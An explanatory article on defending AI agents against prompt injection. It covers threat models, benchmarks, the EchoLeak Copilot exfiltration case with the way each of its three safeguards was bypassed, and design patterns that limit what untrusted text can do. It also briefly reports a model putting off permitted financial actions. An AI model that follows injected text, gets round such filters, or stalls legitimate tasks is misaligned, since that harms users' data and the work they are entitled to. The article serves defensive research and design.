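# Security boundaries in AI agents that plan, choose tools and read untrusted content

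## How an agent works and where trust enters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling tools and using their results. A tool is a function the model can request, such as reading an email, sending a message or paying a bill. Agents manage inboxes and calendars, book travel, write software and operate web browsers. Most of these jobs require them to read text from people the user has never met.

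A language model receives its instructions and the content it reads as one stream of text, so an outsider who gets a sentence into that stream may be able to change what the agent does. Some developers train models to ignore such sentences or try to filter them out before the model reads them. Others redesign the agent, dividing the work among several components or placing ordinary software between the model and its tools, so that an attacker who deceives the model can do less. How much an agent needs these boundaries depends on how the common design, which lacks them, works.

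### The agent loop

The model in an agent never runs anything itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, explains that the developer specifies which tools exist and what inputs they accept, the model emits a structured request, and other code carries it out. If a user types "pay the bill in this email", the exchange runs roughly as follows.

1. The program sends the model the user's request and the list of tools.
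2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the values to pass to it. Programmers call these values arguments. Here the model requests the email-reading tool, and the argument identifies the message.
3. The program runs the tool and obtains the text of the email.
4. The program adds that text to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model.
5. The model replies with a second tool call, this time for the payment tool, with a recipient and an amount as arguments. The program makes the payment, adds the confirmation to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message with no tool call in it.

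Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle for Codex, OpenAI's software-writing agent. Each new prompt (the full text sent to the model) begins with an exact copy of the previous one and ends with the latest tool result. A single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, and the history carries over to the user's next request. The text of the email therefore stays in the prompt for every later decision, at least until the conversation grows too long and Codex replaces it with a condensed version.

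### Four roles in one payment

Paying the bill involves four roles. Planning means deciding to read the email first and pay second. Reading untrusted content means working out from the email what the user owes and to whom. Selecting the tool means choosing the one that makes payments rather than the one that forwards messages. Writing the arguments means specifying the recipient and the amount.

In the loop above, one model fills all four roles. It selects the payment tool and writes the arguments in a single output, and the program receives only the finished call. That call looks the same whether the account number came from the user's request or from a stranger's email.

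The user's request also omits the account number and the amount, so the user must expect the agent to take both from the email. An agent that ignored the email would be safe from its sender but could not pay the bill. The agent therefore has to use some untrusted text, and the designer has to decide which sources may set the payee and the amount.

### Prompt injection and threat models

Untrusted content is text or images that may come from someone other than the user or developer, such as emails, web pages and tool results. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. Many papers call this indirect prompt injection and use "direct" for cases where the attacker types into the agent's own input box. According to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), an injected instruction can influence which tool the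 model selects, what arguments it supplies, or how it interprets the results of earlier calls.

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models offer no equivalent, because a model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark untrusted passages and train a model to rank the user's words above them, but an attacker can still look for text that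 makes the model disregard the marks. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, and recommends limiting what the system can do, using software that contains no language model to enforce the limits.

Whether a given limit is adequate depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker controls, what the attacker wants and which parts are assumed sound. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives a fairly complete threat model for an agent that keeps information from one request to the next. The attacker can plant content in emails, web pages, documents and database records, and can also control some third-party tools, including the names and descriptions that the model reads when choosing among them. The attacker wants to change the plan, make a sensitive action depend on a value the attacker chose, or send private data to someone who should not have it. Girrens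 and Wang assume that the user's request is honest and that whoever installed the agent configured its rules correctly. They exclude model failures unrelated to the movement of information.

A security result holds only under its threat model. For example, if a defence assumes that tool descriptions are honest, its test results don't show whether it protects an agent whose owner installs tools from strangers.

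### Changing the action or changing a value

Control flow is the sequence of actions an agent takes. Data flow is the movement of values from one action to another. In the bill example, the control flow is "read, then pay", and the data flow carries an account number and an amount from the email to the payment.

An attack on control flow makes the agent do something the user never requested, such as forwarding the contents of the mailbox. It succeeds where the design assumes that reading content cannot affect what the agent does next. An attack on data flow leaves the sequence of actions unchanged. The agent reads the email and pays the bill, as the user wished, but the money goes to the attacker's account. Girrens and Wang observe that a data-flow attack need not contain any instruction. A false account number on an ordinary-looking invoice is enough, and a filter that searches for suspicious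 commands would miss it.

*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) compares taking over an agent's control flow to running arbitrary code on someone's computer, and changing a value to corrupting one variable in a program that otherwise runs as written. The corrupted variable can still affect which steps the program takes. If the plan is to pay bills under $500 automatically and ask the user about larger ones, a false amount can make the agent pay a larger bill without asking, but it cannot add a step that the plan lacks.

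Control-flow attacks give the attacker more freedom, but data-flow attacks are generally harder to prevent, as *AttriGuard* (2026) explains. A designer can remove tools that the task does not require, but this does not stop an attacker who needs only the remaining ones. The bill-paying agent, for example, must have the payment tool.

### Three older security ideas

Agent designers borrow heavily from work on shared computers in the 1970s and 1980s. The principle of least privilege, from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), is that every program and user should operate with only the privileges necessary for the job. This limits the damage from an error and reduces the number of programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. David C relays a strict version for agents, in which a model that processes text from some party keeps only the privileges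 that party would have. Under that rule, an agent asked to pay a stranger's bill could no longer pay it after reading it, which is safe but defeats the purpose of the request. Much of the difficulty in agent design comes from tasks like this one.

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into misusing its authority. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler (a program that translates other programs) had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also wrote debugging output to any file the user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had authority from both the user and the system, and could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's remedy was the capability,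 a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to write to it. The compiler would then use the user's token to write the user's output. An agent that pays from the user's account because of a stranger's email is in much the same position as the compiler. David C considers the agent's position worse, and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

A reference monitor is a check that every action must pass. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) required that it be tamper-proof, impossible to bypass, and small enough for analysts to test completely. He judged one commercial operating system of the time, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too large. In an agent, the obvious position for such a check is between the model's tool call and the code that executes it. A policy enforcer, which some papers call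 a runtime monitor, is ordinary software that sits there and allows or blocks each call by stated rules. The language model cannot itself meet Anderson's requirements, because the attacker's text reaches it and nobody can test it completely. Dehghantanha (2026), in *SoK*, therefore treats the model as an untrusted source of code, whose output other software must validate before anything runs.

### AgentDojo and its two measures

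Most published tests of these ideas use the same benchmark, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated settings with working tools and invented data: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. *AgentDojo* includes 97 user tasks, some of which need as many as 18 tool calls, and 27 attacker goals. It pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, and places the injections in content that the agent comes across during the task.

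| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Pairs in 2024 | Pairs in version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 | 949 |

The counts for version 1.2.1 come from *SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injections. All the growth is in the workspace setting, which now supplies well over half of the pairs, so overall percentages from 2024 and 2026 are not quite comparable.

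In one of the banking tasks, which closely resembles the running example, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. After each run, ordinary code inspects the agent's answer and the state of the simulated bank to check whether the task succeeded, and separate code checks whether the attacker's goal was met. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model for grading, because an injection that worked on the agent might also work on the grader.

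The benchmark has two main measures. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks an agent completes, and researchers report it with and without attacks. Attack success rate is the share of attempted injections that achieve the attacker's goal. As *SecOPD* defines these measures, one run can count towards both, since an agent may pay the bill and then also carry out the attacker's instruction, so the two need not add up to 100%.

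Neither attack success rate nor utility is informative alone. An agent that refuses every request scores zero on both. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a milder form of this in *Render Before Reading* (2026), where its attack success rate was zero under its default instructions. The logs showed that it often put off financial actions when the request lacked detail, so before testing their defence, the researchers instructed it to act without asking for clarification. Girrens and Wang reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.0% with strict rules about which data may influence which actions, but the same rules lowered utility from 53.0% to 29.0%.

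The benchmark can distort the results. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that in the bill-paying task the injected text replaced the details of the bill, so no agent could complete the payment. Failing that task lowers measured utility under attack but provides no information about the defence. The mix of tasks also affects the results. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a simple form of least privilege, in which the model picks the tools it will need before it reads anything untrusted, and attack success fell to 7.5%. They attribute much of this to user tasks that only require reading, while the attacker's goal requires sending or changing something. In 17% of the pairs of user task and attacker goal, the user's task already needs every tool the attacker needs, so the restriction gives no protection.

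### Why a fixed set of attacks is not enough

A low attack success rate covers only the attacks that were tested, so other attacks may still work. Saltzer and Schroeder called preventing all unauthorised use a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because it requires showing that every possible threat has been anticipated. Anderson had made a similar point about the "tiger teams" that organisations hired to break into their own computers. A team could find a flaw by getting in, but if it failed, the system's security remained unknown.

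In January 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, published a test of an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded in 11% of cases. Testers from the centre and the UK AI Security Institute then used some of the test's workspace tasks to develop new attacks against this model, and tried them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded in 81% of cases. Although the model is now old, the result still shows that testing an agent only against existing attacks can greatly understate its vulnerability to new ones.

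Repetition helps the attacker too, because a model can respond differently to the same input. An injection with a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts. NIST repeated attacks for five attacker goals 25 times each, and average success rose from 57% to 80%. The average would have risen to nearly 100% if every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, so some attacks must have kept failing across repeated attempts.

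People attacking current defences test them harder than any stored list of attacks does. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. They found at least one successful attack against every model, though the number of successes varied sharply between models.

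## One model in all four roles

In the common agent loop, the model that reads a stranger's email also plans the next step, selects the tool and writes its arguments. Critics say this lets a single failure defeat the whole design if the model is deceived. Defenders reply that models have become so hard to deceive that this seldom happens.

### The brittleness argument

Once the bill-paying agent opens the email, the stranger's text is in the same prompt as the user's request. As David C objected, the model has no dependable way to separate instructions from data. Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, made the same point at the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

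Training only makes a model tend to rank the user's words above those in an email. In an operating system, by contrast, if a program lacks permission to open a file, nothing the program reads can change that.

If the model mistakes one sentence of the email for a request from the user, that mistake can affect the step it takes next, the tool it names and the values it passes, because all three are decided in a single tool call. The attacker doesn't have to defeat planning, tool selection and argument writing separately.

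Software outside the model might catch the change if it had a record of the intended plan. The common loop produces no such record, because the model decides each step only when it gets there. The lack of a plan also makes formal analysis harder. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, proves security results by comparing an agent with a reference version that runs the same plan but never obeys untrusted content. The analysis excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because without a plan from before the first untrusted read, they have no reference version.

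Dehghantanha counts the model among the components that, if compromised, undermine the security of the whole system, and says operators must assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. In the combined design, the model makes every decision.

### The design and the model

The structural claim about the combined design is that nothing outside the model stops a misread sentence from controlling every role. This is separate from the empirical claim that current models often misread such sentences.

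Tests measure how often injections fool a model, but the system's design determines how much an attacker gains when one succeeds. A model that resisted 9,999 injections out of 10,000 would refute the empirical claim that models are easy to fool, but the remaining injection would still give the attacker control of the plan, the tool and the arguments. A model that is very easy to fool may be harmless if all it can do is write summaries that nobody acts on.

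The structural claim supports only the conclusion that an error in reading should not also give an attacker control of the planning. Dividing the roles would not stop every attack, because a false account number on an invoice could mislead a separate reading component just as easily.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office programs, including Outlook and Teams. More than 10,000 businesses had adopted it by mid-2024. When an employee asks it a question, retrieval software finds relevant passages in emails and files the employee has permission to read, and adds them to the model's prompt. In early 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this to obtain a company's private data by sending an employee one email. They named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) analyses it in detail.

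The attacker needed no account at the company and no access to Copilot. Security researchers call the flaw "zero-click" because the employee did not have to click on anything. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot something that led the retrieval software to pick up the email. The prompt then contained both the attacker's text and the company's private material. A single model read both, decided which private details to use and wrote the answer.

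The program that displayed Copilot's answers could automatically request content from web addresses in them, and such a request could carry private data to an outside server. Writing an address into an answer therefore worked much like calling a tool with that address as its argument. Because Copilot could not send email by itself, a list of its tools would have looked fairly safe, and a policy enforcer that examined only the official tool calls would not have blocked the request.

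The attack put at risk whatever Copilot could retrieve for that employee, including internal files and messages. Copilot restricted each employee to material they were entitled to see, but this could include sensitive content, as heise online's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out. The access rule worked as intended but did not protect this data, because Copilot used the employee's legitimate access on behalf of the attacker, which makes it another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

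Microsoft had three relevant safeguards in place. Reddy and Gujral explain how each one failed.

| Safeguard | What it depended on | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier that screened incoming text for injections | Hostile text looking different from business correspondence | The researchers' email resembled an ordinary message to a colleague |
| A filter that removed outside links from answers | Recognising every form a link can take | It missed one form |
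| A browser rule that allowed content only from approved domains | Approved services not passing requests on to other sites | One approved Microsoft service did pass them on |

All three looked for something suspicious in the text or the address, and none tracked whether an outsider's email had caused the release of internal data. Reddy and Gujral recommend access rules based on provenance, the record of where a value came from, and a strict separation between outside messages and internal documents. They also suggest marking outside text, a weaker measure that relies on the model to respect the marks.

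Microsoft's advisory of June 11, 2025, reproduced in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes an "AI command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft said that it had already fully mitigated the flaw, that customers did not need to act and that nobody had exploited it. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

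Aim Security had reported the problem privately in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot began to strip certain links and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. The first change blocks one route by which data could leave the system. The second restores a boundary between outsiders and internal data, though Copilot may then miss an outside email that the employee needs.

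Microsoft classified the Copilot flaw as command injection, a long-established class of software flaw. stack.watch's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025) quotes a general definition of injection flaws, in which software fails to neutralise "special elements" in outside input and does not verify its assumptions about which parts are data and which are control. A prompt has no fixed set of such elements to neutralise, because any sentence in it might act as a command. In June 2026 Microsoft disclosed another Copilot flaw under the same title, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and also classified it as command injection.

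*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in the 2025 version of ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that investigates questions on the web. If a user had connected it to Gmail, a hostile email could make it search the inbox for private information and send it to the attacker. The agent sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have seen no trace of it on its own network. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, and there is no evidence of real victims.

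### Training, filters and confirmation

Developers have good reasons to keep the combined design. A single model can change its approach as it learns more about a task, and strict rules about data can make an agent much less useful, as Girrens and Wang found. If deception became rare enough, many developers would reasonably prefer a well-trained model to a more restrictive architecture.

Training is the most direct way to make deception rarer. OpenAI has built an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which developed through self-play, improving through repeated contests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives results from GPT-Red's attacks. Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an automated attacker can produce new ones as fast as the model learns to resist old ones.

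Filters give a system a second chance to catch an injection. Boris Cherny of Anthropic attributes the company's best results to three layers: the model's own training, probes that detect injections, and Auto Mode, a feature of the coding agent Claude Code. Together they bring the success rate of injections to about zero, according to a statement in ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card*. Only the first layer belongs to the model alone, so the figure doesn't show that a developer could safely omit the other two.

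User confirmation gives a person the chance to refuse an action after the model has made a mistake. It works best when risky actions are infrequent and the user can judge them. A user may cancel a payment to an unfamiliar payee, but can't spot a false account number without knowing the supplier's real one. The approval must also be specific, because general permission to use a tool doesn't restrict the arguments passed to it, as Dongol shows.

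Asking a person to confirm actions can also fail. In EchoLeak, the employee saw an answer but no action to approve. Fogel warns that manual review and lists of approved commands, which work for human operators, can fail when an agent does the work. In some attacks, the list helped the attacker because it already contained the commands they needed.

Such defences did poorly against determined attackers in research published in 2025. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reported that adaptive attacks, which the attacker tailors to a particular defence, got past twelve published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. Newer models have done considerably better in tests.

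### Success rates in 2026

AI labs publish many of their security results in system cards, the safety reports released with new models. The table below draws on coverage of these results by VentureBeat, TechRepublic, Digital Applied (2026), The Decoder (*Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*) and Cross (2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes the GPT models.

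| Model and date | Setting | Attempts | Attack success | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
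| Claude Fable 5, June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Claude Opus 5, July | General test by the security company Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5, July | Web browsing, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Average over attempts | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| GPT-6 Sol, October | OpenAI's tests of indirect injection | Not stated | 2.87% | Cross |

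The last figure is 100% minus the 97.13% of attacks that GPT-6 Sol resisted. Because the laboratories use different attacks and tasks, the table cannot be used to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. Comparisons within one test are more useful. On Gray Swan's test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for its successor, Opus 5. On the coding test, Fable 5's figure was 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8.

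The setting an agent works in can affect its security more than the choice of model. No attack on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the restricted coding environment, but one attempt in six succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. A company that read only the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a graphical interface.

OpenAI's figures also depend strongly on where the attack comes from. GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the hostile text comes from the user. It failed nearly 300 times as often on indirect attacks, the kind that agents face when they read email and web pages.

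Progress has been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 showed comparable declines. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5's good result in coding therefore does not carry over to every other use of that model.

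Even if the 129 browsing scenarios were a random sample of everything an attacker might try, zero successes would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. Attackers don't choose at random, so the true rate may be higher still. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and says that no other known benchmark has had any success against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Other tests may therefore have found nothing because their tasks were too easy or their attacks too weak.

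### Is a low rate enough?

Whether 2% or 3% is acceptable depends partly on how many chances the attacker gets. NIST had already found that repeated attempts help the attacker, and Gray Swan's results for Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, show the effect over more attempts. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with a single strong attack, 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred.

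If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.953ⁿ, or 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The measured figures are lower, especially for a hundred attempts, so some targets must have been much harder than others, as in NIST's test. Retrying still raised the attacker's chances from about one in twenty to nearly two in three.

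An average rate can hide this variation. A rate of 3% might mean that every attack works 3% of the time, or that 3% of attacks work every time. The second possibility is worse for users of a widely sold agent, because an attacker could buy access to the same agent, rehearse in private until one attack worked reliably, and send it once to each victim. Limiting repeated attempts against one mailbox would not prevent that. TechRepublic cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe its test environments, not the probability of a breach in actual use.

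The size of the possible loss matters just as much. Suppose an agent meets 1,000 injections a year and 0.1% of them succeed, an average of one a year. If the agent can make only one payment of up to $50, the expected loss is at most $50 a year. The time lost to a separate planner or constant approval requests could easily cost more than that. If the agent can read a law firm's client files, one success might expose years of confidential work, and the disclosure can't be undone.

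A well-known rule of thumb for recognising the dangerous cases is the software developer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Meta's related "rule of two" allows an agent at most two of these properties in any session that doesn't require human approval. Fogel considers both ideas useful for limiting damage but incomplete, because researchers have demonstrated attacks with only two of the properties. For instance, an agent that can't communicate externally might still delete or falsify the files it can edit.

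EchoLeak shows how easily a developer can underestimate the third property. Copilot had no tool for sending email, yet displaying an answer could still send data out. Before claiming that an agent can do little harm, a developer needs to check everything that reacts to its output, including the programs that display it.

A well-trained model with filters may be enough protection for an agent with little access and small spending limits. The bill-paying agent is harder to restrict because it has to read a private mailbox, take details from a stranger's message and send money to an outside account. A user who has to check every detail by hand gains little from having an agent. Fogel argues that for agents that can act, developers should also constrain what an agent can do after an injection succeeds, rather than only try to prevent injections.

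## Six design patterns that limit what untrusted content can do

If some injections will always get through, a developer has to decide in advance what a deceived model can do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six standard designs for setting those limits and applies them to ten kinds of agent. Its fourteen authors come from ETH Zurich, IBM, Google and several other organisations.

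The patterns follow the rule that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. At a minimum, the agent must then have no access to tools that could damage or leak data. Its output must also be safe for the people or systems that receive it, a requirement that Copilot's output did not meet in EchoLeak.

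Applied strictly, the rule would stop the bill-paying agent from working, as strict least privilege would. Most of the six patterns are less strict. They protect the choice of actions but leave some of the values open to attack.

| Pattern | Who reads untrusted text | Who chooses the tools | Who fills in the arguments | What an attacker can still change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | No model reads tool results | The model, from a fixed list | The developer in advance, or the model from the user's request | Nothing through tool results |
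| Plan-then-execute | The model, after it has written the plan | The model, before it reads anything untrusted | The model, partly in the plan and partly after reading | Any argument the plan leaves open |
| Map-reduce | A separate model for each item, without tools | The main agent | Ordinary code or a second model, using restricted answers | The answer about the attacker's own item |
| Dual LLM | A separate model without tools | A model that never sees untrusted text | The same model, using placeholders that ordinary software replaces | The values behind the placeholders |
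| Code-then-execute | Separate models that the program calls | The model that writes the program | The program, from its variables | Values, and any branch that depends on them |
| Context minimization | The model that first handles the user's request | The same model | The same model | The first tool call, and later steps only through what remains in the prompt |

### Action selector and plan-then-execute

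In the action-selector pattern, the model translates a request into one or more actions from a list that the developer wrote, and never sees the results. A customer service chatbot might fetch a link to the customer's last order or open the password-change page. An action can also be a template, such as a database query with blanks for the model to fill.

Text in an email or a database can't influence a model that never reads it, but the developer has to foresee everything users will want. A bill-paying agent of this kind could pay a saved supplier a fixed monthly amount, but it couldn't pay a bill from someone new.

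Plan-then-execute lets the model read tool results, but only after it has committed to a list of actions. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user asks an assistant with access to an inbox and a calendar to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The model first plans two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to john.doe@company.com, with the body still blank. The program opens the calendar only after this plan is written.

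Anyone who can send the user an invitation may be able to put text in that calendar. The text can't add a third tool call, and it can't redirect the email because the plan already contains the address, but it can still change the body of the email. The boss might receive a schedule with a meeting missing, or a request for approval that appears to come from a trusted employee. In their case study of a similar assistant, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a message altered this way could carry a new injection to a coworker.

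The choice of recipient is safe here only because the model could name him before reading anything. In another request from that case study, the user wants the assistant to tell their regular collaborators about a vacation. The assistant has to work out who they are from past emails and meetings, so untrusted data helps determine the recipients. The plan also has to allow for a number of messages that is unknown at the start.

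In the defence that Debenedetti and colleagues tried on AgentDojo, the model only had to choose its set of tools in advance. A plan is stricter because it also fixes the order of the calls and any arguments the model already knows. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) also recommends giving each step access only to the tool it needs. If the first step is to calculate a total and the second is to email it, the email tool should be unavailable during the calculation.

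The design can also let a complete agent with its own loop carry out a step. This adds flexibility, but inside that step a model again reads results and chooses what to do next, so the protection depends on how few tools the step has.

### Map-reduce and the dual LLM pattern

The map-reduce pattern is named after a method of dividing a large computation among many machines. Suppose a user asks an agent to find this month's invoices in a folder and email them to accounting. If one model reads every file, one hostile file could make it collect other documents and send them to an attacker. In the map-reduce version, a separate model examines each file and can answer only yes or no. Another component then gathers the files marked "yes" and emails them to accounting.

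Hostile text in a file can now only cause that file to be classified as an invoice, which an attacker could also achieve by writing a fake invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use another model to write and send the email. That model must attach the chosen files without opening them, or the hostile text will reach a model with tools.

The component that combines the answers can also be ordinary code that tolerates a few bad inputs. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a shopping agent built this way. A model without tools reads each product review and returns two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for its relevance. The agent that makes the purchase sees the median scores and the number of reviews. If there are many reviews, one hostile review can barely change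 the medians.

Map-reduce is a special case of the dual LLM (large language model) pattern, which Willison (2023) proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, two years before the paper. A privileged model takes instructions from the user and can call tools. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and the developer assumes that it may start behaving maliciously at any moment. The controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the two models. Willison illustrates the design with a request to summarise the user's latest email.

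1. The privileged model asks for the latest email and gives the result a name, $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under that name. It doesn't show the text to the privileged model.
3. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller replaces the name with the text of the email, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the user the actual summary.

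The privileged model can pass symbolic variables such as $VAR1 to tools or to the quarantined model, but it never receives their contents. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to sort text into a fixed set of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is one of them and safely pass it to the privileged model.

To pay the bill, the privileged model would ask for the account number and the amount as two variables and pass both to the payment tool. The stranger's email couldn't add a tool call, but a false account number in it would still reach the payment tool. Researchers at Google DeepMind identified this weakness in 2025 with a similar example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document at the address given in some meeting notes. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection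 attacks* that an attacker who can influence the notes can make the quarantined model return a different address.

Private data can also leak through a variable. Dongol analyses a plan in which the quarantined model has access to private notes while it drafts a reply. An injection makes the model quote the notes, and the plan then sends the reply as intended. Withholding the notes from the quarantined model would prevent this leak, but some replies need them.

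Willison himself called the design "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection. The design also assumes that the user's input is safe, which is false if someone tricks the user into pasting hostile text.

Some systems described as "dual LLM" omit the central restriction. In *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of multiple agents, the privileged model reads a free-text summary written by the quarantined model. The quarantined model is instructed not to pass on commands, so the defence depends on the model that Willison expected to fail. Test results for this version therefore reveal little about his design.

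### Code-then-execute and context minimization

In the code-then-execute pattern, a model turns the user's request into a complete program before anything runs. The program can call tools, as well as quarantined models that process untrusted text. The program for the schedule request has three lines. They read the calendar, have a quarantined model format the result, and email that result to John Doe. Google DeepMind's CaMeL uses this pattern.

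A program can contain loops and conditions, so it can handle the vacation notice, where the number of recipients is unknown at the start. It also shows where each value comes from and where it goes. Software can use this to track untrusted values and block some of their uses, but the basic pattern doesn't require such checks. Without them, hostile calendar text can change the email to the boss, as it can under plan-then-execute.

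Context minimization deals mainly with a different source of hostile text, the user's own request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues count attacks by users as prompt injection, and also consider users who unknowingly paste in an attacker's text. In their example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to talk it into a large discount. The chatbot first turns the request into a database query for current offers. The program then deletes the customer's message from the prompt so the message can't influence how the model presents the offers.

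The customer's words can still affect the query, and the protection depends on what else remains in the prompt. In one case study, a medical chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, looks them up in a database or consults a doctor, and then explains the diagnosis. If the program deletes the patient's message but keeps the summary, an injection may survive in the summary. Deleting the summary as well prevents this, but then the chatbot can't respond to anything the patient said when it explains the diagnosis. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also consider recording the symptoms in a fixed form with no free text, which would keep most of the chatbot's usefulness if the form can describe the symptoms adequately.

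### The file-searching assistant

The ten case studies cover a file-searching assistant, a database agent, an email and calendar assistant, a customer service chatbot, a booking assistant, a product recommender, a résumé screener, two medical chatbots and a software engineering agent. For most of them, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start with a naive design and then present safer ones, noting how each affects usefulness and security. Their analysis is theoretical, and they give no benchmark results.

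The file-searching assistant helps users find and organise files on their computers. A user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, sort a downloads folder into categories, or identify songs through an online service and rename the files. The attacker controls the contents and names of one or more files and wants to run harmful commands or steal data.

| Design | What the user loses | What a hostile file can still do |
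|---|---|---|
| The model can run any command | Nothing in principle, though the model may delete files by mistake | Make the assistant run any command |
| The user approves every command | Time and convenience, and many users won't understand the commands | Get a harmful command approved because it looks innocent |
| Action selector | Most of the ability to search by meaning | Nothing, because the model never reads the files |
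| Plan-then-execute | Tasks in which one command depends on the result of another | Misuse the commands in the plan |
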